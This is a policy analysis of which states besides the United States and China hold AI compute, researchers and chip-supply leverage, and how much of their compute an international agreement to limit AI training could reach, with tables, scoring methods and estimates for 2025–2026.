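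Training a frontier model may require only a small number of researchers. DeepSeek's 356 authors would be less than 4% of the Carnegie sample, and not all of them worked on every model. Counts of notable models roughly indicate which countries have assembled such teams. Stanford HAI credits 50 of the 2025 notable models to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea, with one each for Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. Singapore is not on that list, despite its strong universities. The surveys can't show whether a country with several thousand researchers has the particular few hundred people who could train a frontier model.

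### Why researchers are harder to commit than chips

A government that agrees to limit AI can close a data center, but it has much less control over the people who work there. It can stop funding certain research or ban it on its territory, as the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require. But researchers can still move to a country that hasn't signed and take their knowledge with them without an export license.

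Elite researchers often move between countries. Kaiming He, for example, went from Beijing to the United States and now holds posts at MIT and Google DeepMind. Even after the decline in mobility, 42% of the authors in the 2022 sample worked outside the country of their first degree. Europe keeps only 60% of the researchers it educates, compared with 77% for South Korea and 89% for the United States. If a single European state accepted strict limits on its researchers, some of them would probably leave, and the state would lose capacity without reducing the world's total.

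States can influence migration, but mostly among researchers who haven't settled yet. In the 2019 data, 88% of Chinese-educated researchers who finished graduate study in the United States stayed there. Where researchers go for a doctorate usually matters most, so a change in visa policy may take years to affect the number of experienced researchers. Washington has restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students since 2020, and it has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them.

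In 2020 MacroPolo calculated that if every Chinese-educated researcher in the United States had to return to China, the United States would lose 29% of its top researchers and China's number would more than double. If 42% of the NeurIPS authors in the United States in 2025 have a Chinese first degree, a similar return would raise China's share of all NeurIPS authors from 41% to about 55% and lower the American share from 34% to about 20%. Sheehan and Zhuang's results make it unlikely that so many researchers would leave by choice, but they are of little use for predicting the effects of an expulsion.

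The same mobility limits what the two powers can offer other states. Easier American visas would appeal to many Indian or Singaporean researchers, but their governments might worry about losing them. India already has the largest net outflow in the Zeki data. Paying for laboratories and doctoral places in researchers' home countries would build capacity that those states keep for longer, though some graduates would still leave. Promises about researchers are also hard to verify. Inspectors can check that a building still holds 40,000 chips, but they can't easily tell whether an engineer who has moved into finance is advising a laboratory abroad. So a state's researchers are better evidence of what it could build than of what it could credibly agree to withhold, and the comparison with compute has to account for this.

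## Which capable states fall in each network

South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but has few known AI data centers. Malaysia has many data centers, a lot of them serving Chinese customers, but makes no advanced chips. Ranking the two countries' importance in a bargain over AI requires combining counts that share no unit, and the ranking depends heavily on the method.

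### Combining scores

Suppose an analyst scores two invented states from 0 to 1 on compute, researchers and chip production. The uneven state gets 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the even state gets 0.4 on all three. The analyst could rate each state by its average score, its geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) or its lowest score.

$$\text{Average:}\quad \frac{0.9+0.5+0.1}{3} = 0.50 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.40$$

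$$\text{Geometric mean:}\quad \sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.36 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.40$$

$$\text{Weakest link:}\quad 0.10 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.40$$

The average ranks the uneven state higher, while the weakest-link rule and the geometric mean rank the even one higher. The results differ because the rules make different assumptions about how far a surplus of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The average allows this at a fixed rate. If compute has half the weight and the other inputs a quarter each, one extra point of compute cancels out the loss of two points of researchers, however few researchers remain. The weights therefore work as exchange rates, though people often read them as measures of importance. The weakest-link rule allows no substitution. The geometric mean allows some, but less as any score approaches zero.

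The analyst also has to turn raw counts into scores, which can matter more than the choice of rule. The United States had roughly 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025 (72% of about 20 million). If that total scores 1 on a linear scale, a state with 24,000 H100e scores 0.002. On a logarithmic scale that starts at 1,000 H100e, the same state scores 0.33:

$$\frac{\log(24{,}000/1{,}000)}{\log(14{,}400{,}000/1{,}000)} \approx 0.33$$

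The linear scale gives almost every country a compute score of nearly zero, while the logarithmic scale gives a country with one mid-sized supercomputer a third of the American score. I can't see a neutral way to choose between them.

Most published AI indices use a weighted average. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool both combine dozens of indicators, including some for investment and government policy, so high marks for policy or start-up funding can make up for a lack of chips. In their 2024 editions, Tortoise ranked Singapore third and Stanford ranked it tenth. Stanford ranked the UAE fifth, while Tortoise left it out of the top ten. The OECD warns that users "easily and often" misinterpret composite indexes, because it is hard to tell what went into them.

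#### The nuclear precedent

Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to work out which states could build a nuclear weapon. Jo and Gartzke (2007) gave each state one point for each of seven inputs it had and added up the points. Their *Codebook and Data Notes* (2006) lists the inputs as uranium deposits, metallurgy, chemical engineering, nitric acid production, nuclear engineering, skill with explosives and electronics, and electricity. Nobody publishes a count of metallurgists who could work on a bomb, so Jo and Gartzke used stand-ins. A state that produced crude steel or aluminum got the point for metallurgy, and one that made motors and radios or televisions got the point for explosives and electronics.

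This sum treats the seven inputs as interchangeable, but some are much harder to acquire than others. A state that lacks only the required three years of reactor experience scores six out of seven, the same as a state that lacks only a fertilizer plant, which is much easier to acquire. None of the inputs covers the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium to produce the explosive material, so a state could earn all seven points and still be years away from a weapon.

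Jo and Gartzke used yes-or-no inputs because they saw no clear way to set thresholds for quantities. That is defensible for steel, but for AI compute it would give a state with 500 H100e the same point as one with 5 million. Their index correlates at 0.987 with Stephen Meyer's older ten-input index, but both add up much the same industrial indicators, so their agreement is weak evidence that adding up indicators was the right rule.

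The index has two versions. One treats an ability as permanent once a state has acquired it, and the other counts only what the state still produces. The first might suit researchers, who keep their skills for years. The second suits compute much better, since a cluster that was impressive in 2023 is now a tiny share of the world total.

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, objected that such indices treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore measurement error. They estimated how much each indicator reveals, using a statistical model from the same family as the one that places states by their UN votes. Applied to AI, their approach would have the same weakness as that model, because both place every state on a single line. The Netherlands has a worldwide monopoly on EUV machines but little compute, so no single position would describe it well.

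Capacity is also a poor guide to what a state will do with it. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have had latent nuclear capacity at some time, but only ten that obtained weapons.

### Building a model and blocking one

For AI, the best rule depends on whether the analyst wants to know who could build a frontier model or who could stop others from building one.

Building a model requires chips, electricity and an experienced team at the same time, so it is reasonable to rate a state by its weakest input. But the rating should count only inputs that the state can't buy or rent. In 2023 a government institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models, on chips in Amazon's cloud. A rating based only on chips in the UAE would have implied that the institute couldn't train that model. Under an agreement that limited training, renting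 chips would presumably be much harder, and a shortage at home would matter more.

To block a model, a state needs only one product that the developer can't replace, so its highest score is the best measure of this ability. The uneven state scores 0.9 on this measure and the even one 0.4. The Netherlands would rank among the most capable states in the world by its highest score but among the less capable by its lowest. An average would put it somewhere in the middle, which would misrepresent both its ability to build models and its ability to block them.

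### Nineteen states

The table covers the states most likely to matter outside the United States and China. Its figures for operating compute are the weakest. The customs estimate implies that all third states together had about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it doesn't break this down by state. Most of the systems listed are public supercomputers, because governments publish their chip counts, so the figures are minimums. A dash means no reliable public figure exists. The models listed are the strongest well-documented ones, with their release dates, and newer ones may exist.

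| State | Known operating compute | Large planned site | Domestic model | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Isambard-AI, 5,400 H100e (2025) | Loughton, 58,000 H100e for Microsoft | None near the frontier under British ownership | American owners |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, 6,100 H100e (2025) | Sakai, 150 MW | PLaMo-100B (2024) | American chips, imported fuel |
| South Korea | No major site known (June 2026) | 3 GW in the southwest, 2028 | A.X K1 (about the start of 2026) | American chips, slow grid |
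| Taiwan | — | Foxconn, 100 MW | FoxBrain (2025), adapted from Llama | American protection, imported fuel |
| Netherlands | — | — | GPT-NL, in development | German and American parts for ASML |
| Germany | JUPITER, 24,000 H100e (2025) | Lübbenau, 200 MW | FLUX.2, for images (2025) | American chips, slow grid |
| France | — | Fluidstack, 1 GW, 2028 | Mistral Large 3 (2025) | American chips, foreign capital |
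| Canada | — | Bell, up to 500 MW over six sites | Command A (2025) | American chips and clouds |
| Israel | Israel-1, 2,000 H100e (2023), owned by Nvidia | — | Jamba 1.5 Large (2024) | American owners and protection |
| Russia | Yandex, 500 H100e (2021) | — | GigaChat 3 Ultra (2025) | Illicit or Chinese chips |
| Pakistan | — | 2 GW of power for crypto and AI | — | Chinese arms, imported chips |
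| UAE | Microsoft, 6,800 H100e (2025) | Abu Dhabi, 5 GW, 2030 | Falcon 180B (2023) | American licenses |
| Saudi Arabia | — | Neom, 1.5 GW, 2031 | ALLaM 34B (2025) | American licenses |
| India | 38,000 mixed chips in a public pool (2025) | Jamnagar, 1 GW, 2027 | Sarvam 105B (2026) | Imported chips |
| Singapore | — | — | SEA-LION v4 (2025), adapted from foreign models | Scarce land and power |
| Malaysia | Perhaps a few hundred thousand H100e (2026) | — | ILMU (2025) | American chips, Chinese customers |
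| Indonesia | — | — | Sahabat-AI (2024), adapted from foreign models | American chips |
| Brazil | — | TikTok, Ceará, 200 MW | Sabiá-3 (2024) | American chips |
| Kazakhstan | Alem.cloud, 500–1,000 H100e (2025) | — | KAZ-LLM (2024), adapted from Llama | American licenses |

#### How far the national models are from the frontier

The best-documented national models used only a small fraction of frontier compute. The French developer Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. If the chips ran for 100 days at 30% of their rated speed, they performed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3% of the compute behind Grok 4. Falcon 180B can be estimated in another way. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, and the institute used 3.5 trillion fragments:

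$$6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{24}$$

That is less than 1% of Grok 4's run.

The Russian bank Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra with 702 billion parameters, but the model uses only about 36 billion of them to process each token, so training it took far less compute than its size suggests. Several other governments and companies adapted a foreign model instead of training one from scratch. One version of Singapore's SEA-LION starts from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, although Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica. Adapting a model requires skill, but it gives a team little experience of running a large training job.

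Counts of models can make the gap look narrower than it is. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a five-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Training one can cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars. A model can also count for several countries if its authors work in different ones. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute instead and divides each multinational model's compute equally among its countries. By that measure, the United States and China had nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models in August 2026. Poleg has to leave out models with no compute estimate, but the largest of these are probably American, so including them would make third states' share even smaller.

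South Korea leads the third states by number of models, with five on Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025.

### American allies and close partners

#### Europe

*The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, found that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI put that campus at 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 2.4% of the world's cumulative chip sales.

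The comparison covers only large, known sites, so Europe as a whole probably has more compute than New Carlisle. The Carnegie paper puts the EU's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at under 5%, which could be as much as 1 million H100e. If the true figure is close to that, about half of the EU's compute or more is in smaller or unreported sites. The comparison is still fair for a developer choosing where to train a frontier model, because that requires a large site.

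Europe is also building slowly. In June 2025 OpenAI received its first chips at Abilene, Texas, while the European Commission was collecting 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories". By December OpenAI was running about 100,000 GB200s at Abilene, the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. No gigafactory was under construction when the Carnegie report came out, more than a year after the Commission announced the program.

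Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project in Germany takes 42 months from approval to first operation, the longest of the ten countries they studied. Their estimates are 34 months for Britain, 24 for the United States and 22 for the UAE. A German project approved in December 2026 would open around June 2030, and a 100-megawatt site would need about another year to reach full capacity. These estimates exclude early planning and land permits, and individual projects vary widely.

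Britain's rank depends mostly on how an analyst treats Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. Britain has one of the five leading developers if the analyst assigns them by headquarters. Assigning them by owner leaves Britain with strong universities, a public supercomputer with 5,400 chips and a planned site in Loughton that will serve Microsoft. The British government could regulate DeepMind's London offices and staff, but Google could move much of the work to California.

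France has Mistral, probably the strongest independent developer of language models in Europe. The country's largest planned site is a gigawatt campus due in 2028. Epoch AI cites a joint French and Emirati investment plan for it, so some of France's future capacity may depend on a state outside the alliance. Germany has more documented public compute than the other European states in the table, and it makes mirrors that EUV machines need. The Netherlands has more power than either country to restrict chip production elsewhere, but it would struggle to build a frontier model on its own territory.

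#### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan resembles the even state in the invented example. Liu and Turobov find that its companies participate in many layers of the AI supply chain but cover only a few elements in each. Japan has respectable public supercomputers, several developers, and makers of chip tools and materials, but no single asset as strong as Korean memory. It therefore fares better under the weakest-link rule than under an average.

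South Korea's AI capabilities are relatively uneven. It dominates production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and has more notable models than any country except the United States and China. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it, along with Australia and Italy, among allies with no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips. A planned 3-gigawatt site is due in 2028. They estimate that a South Korean project takes 40 months from approval to opening, so the site would have needed approval by August 2025 to open by the end of 2028. More than half of the country's recent power-grid upgrades have run late, one by eight years.

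A separate purchase might change South Korea's position sooner. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If all the chips were as fast as a GB200, they would amount to about 660,000 H100e. That would be enough for a frontier training run at the end of 2026, but the chips will be split among five owners and take years to deliver, by which time a frontier run will probably need several times as many.

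Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but uses few of them to train its own models. For example, the electronics company Foxconn made its FoxBrain model by adapting Meta's Llama on 120 H100s. Like the Netherlands, Taiwan therefore has a great deal of power to block other states' AI development but much less capacity to build AI itself. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop its fabs without damaging them.

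#### Canada and Israel

Canada's best-known developer, Cohere, makes models for businesses and designed Command A to run on just two chips. The country has cheap power and a cold climate, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it among the five most attractive places for a new data center out of the ten countries they assess. Those are reasons to expect more compute in Canada later, but the owners of that compute may well be American.

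Israel's most important contribution is networking. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment connects thousands of chips in a cluster. The engineers are still in Israel, but Nvidia owns the company and the country's largest well-documented AI cluster. An analyst counting by territory would therefore credit Israel with this part of the supply chain, while one counting by headquarters would credit the United States.

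### States close to China

Russia is the most capable of China's close partners in software, but it has little documented hardware. The largest cluster disclosed by Yandex, Russia's main search company, had 1,592 A100s in 2021, or about 500 H100e. The United States and its allies have banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, so Russia depends on smuggling and on whatever Chinese suppliers can spare. Sber and Yandex probably have more chips than they have disclosed, but even ten times the disclosed number would be about 1% of what a frontier training run needs.

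Pakistan set aside 2 gigawatts of electricity in 2025 for cryptocurrency mining and AI data centers, but I know of no large AI cluster there. China supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons, which ties Pakistan to China more closely than any AI project does.

Among WAICO's other members, Vietnam packages chips, and Indonesia and Brazil have some cloud capacity. Based on public evidence, Malaysia is the only member besides China that might host compute relevant to frontier AI, and it is a partner of both the US and China.

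### States between the two

The United States now requires licenses for advanced chips exported to every state in this group except India. Its November 2026 rule added license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, and restored older ones for several groups of countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. The rule also formally rescinded most of the January 2025 tier system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

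India is therefore freer to buy chips than the others, but building data centers there has been slow. The American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that if India could build as quickly as the UAE, it would be a more attractive location than the United States. The conglomerate Reliance plans a gigawatt site at Jamnagar, enough power for about 450,000 chips by Epoch AI's conversion. The government's pool of 38,000 chips includes both fast and slow models, so its size in H100e is unclear.

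Singapore has excellent researchers for its size but limited land and electricity. Its companies can own or rent data centers in Malaysia or Indonesia, so counting only the data centers in Singapore understates the compute they can use. The November rule makes using data centers abroad harder for Singaporean companies than for American ones.

Malaysia may have more operating AI compute than any other state in the table. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* said it was on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, although that ranking covers all data centers, not just those used for AI. A few hundred thousand H100 equivalents (H100e) would be comparable to all the large, publicly reported European sites combined. Chinese companies train models in Malaysian and Thai data centers, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

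In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that officials lacked proper records of the customers for these chips and had asked Washington for the importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia ranks high for the compute it hosts, but much lower when counting only what its government could direct.

Brazil has a large planned site whose main user would be TikTok. The November rule's exemption for recommendation systems may allow much of TikTok's work there. Indonesia has a large population of AI users and a few national models, but no documented cluster large enough to be relevant to frontier AI.

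Kazakhstan belongs to both AI groupings, which has made it useful as a diplomatic example, but it has too little hardware to affect who builds frontier AI. Its national supercomputer is rated at about 2 exaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, or about 500 if the rating follows Nvidia's practice of assuming that chips can skip zeros in the calculation.

### The Gulf and the war with Iran

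The planned sites in the Gulf are much larger than anything documented there in 2025. By late that year Microsoft had put chips equal to 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together these equal about 26,000 H100e, roughly the size of Germany's JUPITER. In November 2025 Washington authorized up to 35,000 GB300s each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each full allocation equals about 88,000 H100e, less than a fifth of a frontier run at the end of 2026.

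OpenAI and its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus in 2026. If this phase has as much compute per megawatt as Abilene, it would hold about 250,000 H100e, a small part of the 20 million that Epoch AI listed for the complete campus. It would still make the campus the first site in the Gulf with enough compute to be relevant to frontier AI.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain planned to start with 18,000 GB300s, or about 45,000 H100e. The much larger Neom project is less convincing. Epoch AI lists it at 5.1 million H100e by 2031, but the agreement behind it was for $5 billion, or less than $1,000 per H100e. At $40,000 each, B300s cost about $16,000 per H100e. The agreement may cover only the buildings or an early phase, in which case most of the chips still need other funding.

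The 2026 war between the United States and Iran made all of these plans riskier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention a drone strike on an Amazon data center, disruption at the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and Iranian threats against OpenAI's Abu Dhabi campus. Some developers changed their rules on working in person. In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout.

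The Carnegie paper estimates the war's effect with a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center. Before the war, such a site was worth about 3.5% more over its life in the UAE than in the United States, mainly because the UAE builds faster. A short war would delay the site by six months, raise construction costs by 10% and require war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. The Emirati site would then be worth 1.7% less than the American one. The delay alone would roughly cancel the UAE's original advantage.

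If the war dragged on and led to a one-year delay, a 20% rise in construction costs and annual insurance at 1%, the UAE would fall from first place to sixth, 7.8% behind the United States. A one-year delay reduces the value of an American site by about 5.4%, so insurance and higher construction costs account for roughly half of the UAE's drop.

The assumed insurance rate could be too low. One estimate the authors cite put war insurance at $5 million for every $100 million of cover after fighting began, five times the rate in their worst case. That price may have been a brief peak, and an owner might insure only part of a site. The authors also warn that good data on the war's effects are scarce, so these are illustrations of possible effects, not measurements.

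The model's rankings are fragile. An extra year's delay would move the United States from second place to fifth. 100 megawatts is also no longer enough for frontier training, so a developer choosing a site for several gigawatts might care more about available power or the risk of attack. The Gulf governments can still offer land, energy and money, but until more chips are running there, their rank depends mostly on how much of the plans an analyst believes.

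### Which placements are secure

Five of the nineteen states belong to the American network by every measure: Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. All five have a defense treaty with the United States, vote with the West at the UN, signed the Pax Silica declaration and were in the top export tier. France qualifies only if the EU's signature of the declaration counts for its members. Canada is only an observer at Pax Silica. Israel has no defense treaty and was in the middle export tier. Taiwan meets only the export-tier measure, although most analysts would readily place it with the United States.

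No state passes every test for China's network. China's only treaty ally, North Korea, isn't among WAICO's identified members. Russia passes every test except the treaty one. Pakistan votes closer to China and helped found WAICO, but it was in the middle export tier. The placement of all eight states in the in-between group depends on the measure used.

A state with at least as much of every input as another can't rank below it in capability, whether the score is an average, a geometric mean or the weakest input. On the public record, Japan and Germany have at least as much of every input as Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Brazil. South Korea probably does too, but this is harder to show because so little is known about its operating compute.

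Whether South Korea or Malaysia ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. South Korea ranks higher if a country's highest score counts, because of its memory chip industry. Malaysia could rank higher if the lowest score counts and only known sites are included, since South Korea would then score almost nothing for compute. Finding one large South Korean cluster might reverse that order.

No state besides the United States and China clearly has the chips and people to build a frontier model on its own today. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea clearly could block another state from building one, and there is a good case that Japan and Germany could too. All five are close to the United States. States whose alignment is less settled matter mainly for the chips they host or plan to host. Among these, the UAE's rank varies most. In mid-2025 it was ahead of China on a list that included planned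 sites, but the chips Microsoft had installed there by the end of that year amounted to less than a third of one German supercomputer.

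## How much compute each power's offers could reach

About 18% of the world's AI compute, or 3.6 million of roughly 20 million H100e, was outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. Offers from the United States or China could reach only part of it, because American or Chinese companies own many of the chips and host governments can't freely commit the rest. In December 2026 the part they could reach was probably around a million H100e, though it could plausibly have been several times smaller or larger.

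### The calculation

The estimate multiplies four quantities:

$$R = W \times L \times N \times C$$

*W* is the world's AI compute, and *L* is the share of it outside the United States and China. *N* is the share of that compute run by companies from neither country, and *C* is the share of the rest that host governments could legally bind to a promise. *R* is reachable compute.

Epoch AI estimated that AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled 20 million H100e, and 2.5-fold annual growth would have brought that to about 46 million by early December 2026. Production estimates give a similar total. Nvidia should make about 23 million H100e this year and Huawei 0.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 1 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the second quarter and 2 million in the third. Adding all this to the 20 million gives 47 million by the end of the year. That leaves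 out Amazon, AMD and half a year of TPUs, so 46 million is, if anything, too low.

Chips take three to six months to install, so some are not yet running. Those running amounted to 12 to 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 and amount to 29 to 37 million now.

The 18% share of compute outside the United States and China comes from customs records and is probably falling. The United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. If China received its usual 10%, only 12% went to other countries.

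For *N*, the survey by Richardson and colleagues implies that non-American companies run between 19% and 44% of the compute in third states. It found almost no Chinese-operated AI projects, so there is no usable figure for subtracting their compute separately.

No dataset measures *C*. A government can commit a supercomputer it owns at any time. A private cluster may have tenants with contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that it may also have several owners or serve as collateral for a loan. A new law could override those claims, but the state might have to pay compensation. The cases below use guesses for how much of this compute governments could bind: a quarter in the low case, half in the middle case and all of it in the high case.

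| Millions of H100e (low / middle / high) | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute worldwide | 12 / 16 / 20 | 29 / 37 / 46 |
| Outside the United States and China | 2.2 / 2.9 / 3.6 | 4.7 / 5.6 / 8.3 |
| Run by companies from neither country | 0.4 / 0.9 / 1.6 | 0.9 / 1.7 / 3.6 |
| Host could legally commit | 0.1 / 0.4 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 / 3.6 |

The high case includes every chip sold and keeps the 18% share unchanged for December 2026. The low and middle cases include only running chips and assign third states 12% of the compute added worldwide in 2026. The middle case sets *N* at 30%. The true figure is probably well between the low and high cases, because each combines several extreme assumptions.

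The calculation combines two shares that cover different things. The location share covers AI chips delivered since 2022, while the operator share covers data center projects of all kinds, including planned ones, that researchers had catalogued by late 2024. Epoch AI's ownership data can't resolve this mismatch because they don't record where each company's chips are. American cloud companies have probably bought the newest chips faster than local companies, in which case *N* is too high. The high case is therefore best treated as an upper bound on the compute that owners in third states could commit.

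A government could exceed that bound by closing sites that American companies own on its territory. This hardly matters for an American offer, because Washington can regulate those companies at home without paying the host. But Beijing could in principle pay hosts to shut American data centers, which would bring most of the 5.6 million H100e in the middle case within reach. A host that agreed would probably lose its future supply of American chips, though, and the owners could install replacements in another country.

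American export law also affects the two powers' offers differently. A Malaysian company can switch off its Nvidia chips without US permission, but it needs a license to give Chinese companies more than about 760 H100e of computing capacity. Morrison Foerster explains that this limit applies across data centers linked to work as one, and that it covers changes of use long after the original sale. China could therefore pay third states to restrain their use of American chips, but it could lawfully obtain very little use of those chips itself.

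### Compared with a single developer

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was four times the middle estimate of what all third states combined could have committed, and slightly more than the high estimate.

OpenAI has since pulled further ahead. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, which suggests another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, compared with a middle estimate of 5.6 million for all chips running in third states, whoever owns them.

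The middle estimate of 0.8 million is less than six weeks of Broadcom's TPU shipments at the third-quarter rate. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

The reachable compute still matters. A frontier training run at the end of 2026 needs about half a million H100e, so the 0.8 million H100e within reach would be enough if it were in one place. But it is spread across dozens of states, mostly in clusters far too small for such a run, so they would have to pool it.

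### The split between networks

Country data allow only a rough breakdown. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the European Union has under 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, which would be at most about 1 million of the 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Malaysia may have a few hundred thousand. That leaves over 2 million for Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Canada, the Gulf states and everyone else. Public records of individual sites account for little of that remainder.

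If countries are assigned to networks by their membership of Pax Silica and WAICO, Malaysia has nearly all the known compute among China's partners. Its 300,000 H100e would be about 8% of the third-state total. If Malaysia is counted as non-aligned instead, China's other partners have almost no known compute. Moving India and the UAE out of the American network has a much smaller effect, because neither had much documented compute in 2025.

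Malaysia's figure could easily be too low. The country imported $5.3 billion of GPUs in one quarter of 2025, equivalent to about 210,000 chips at $25,000 each, though many may have since left the country. Even a much larger stock would add little to what Malaysia could promise, because foreign companies own or rent so many of the chips there.

### What the existing stock leaves out

#### Data centers that states might agree not to build

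Third states expect to have far more compute in 2031 than now, and could promise to give up some of that growth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that AI data center capacity worldwide will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. The United States would have a little under 70% of the 2031 total, China 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world 11%. Together, Europe and the rest of the world would have about 60 gigawatts, twice the world's capacity in early 2026.

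The forecast assumes that annual growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold as chipmakers run short of EUV machines. At a steady 2.2-fold, capacity would pass 1,500 gigawatts in five years, but Europe 2031 calculates that all the world's EUV machines could support at most 870 gigawatts by then, even if they made only AI chips.

The forecast's regional shares are less reliable than its total. For Europe, it assumes that companies will build most of the projects they have announced, which would take the continent from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 by 2031. Europe's starting share of 5% also looks too high, because if world capacity grows 2.2-fold this year, 2 gigawatts will be about 3% of the year-end total. The rest of the world's 11% share in 2031 would be about 41 gigawatts. The largest announced projects there add up to less than 24, so companies would have to build all of them and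 another 17 gigawatts. China's 15% depends on unpublished work by another group, and measuring in gigawatts makes China's share look larger. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11% in gigawatts and 5% in H100e.

American developers may reach this scale much sooner. Broadcom and two finance companies are arranging more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That is about as much as all of Europe would have in 2031 under the forecast.

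States that are paid not to build can sell plans they would never have carried out. The UAE has announced a 5-gigawatt campus but planned to open only 200 megawatts of it in 2026. Before paying the UAE not to build the other 4.8 gigawatts, a buyer would want to know how much of that capacity already had funding and chips on order.

Giving up a site may also leave the world's total compute unchanged. Europe 2031 argues that chipmakers already produce at close to full capacity, so a data center in one region mostly uses chips that would otherwise have gone to another. If Abu Dhabi canceled its campus, Nvidia would sell the chips to someone else, quite possibly in Texas. The promise would still affect who has compute, which might be worth something to Washington or Beijing.

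#### Supplies that states could withhold

Stopping production does reduce the total. The world will add roughly 30 million H100e in 2026, or about 7.5 million per quarter on average. South Korea has no large known AI cluster, but its companies make 83% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If they stopped selling it for three months and chip output fell in proportion, the world would lose about 6 million H100e once existing stocks ran out. That is seven times the middle estimate of reachable compute.

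An offer to South Korea, Taiwan or the Netherlands would therefore be mainly about supply. It would also have to win over their companies, which governments don't necessarily control, as Liu and Turobov caution. In one respect, China is more vulnerable to a supply cutoff than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply chain, based on how chips move through the whole economy, not only AI.

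#### American data centers in other countries

When an American company builds abroad, the ownership step removes its chips from the estimate. The host country still gains some influence over them, through permits, electricity and the threat of closure. This influence grows if Washington encourages American companies to build there.

Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario would triple Europe's share of compute to 15% by 2031, taking about 9 percentage points, or some 33 gigawatts, from the United States. American companies would probably own a lot of that capacity, so the estimate of reachable compute might barely rise. But European governments could close or tax much more of the hardware that American developers rely on.

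The November 2026 export rule may have a similar effect in Southeast Asia and Brazil. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so they can keep adding compute there that the host country could later threaten to shut down.

### What the United States can offer

Permission to buy American chips is the most valuable thing Washington controls, and the UAE already has much of it. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without individual licenses. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the country (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE also became the first Arab state in A:5, an American export category for trusted partners (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*). The license requirements that Washington restored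 in November presumably still apply to other Emirati buyers.

The department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. None of those reasons involves limiting AI. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return. If Washington later wanted the UAE to restrict training runs, it would have to offer something else or threaten to withdraw the exemption.

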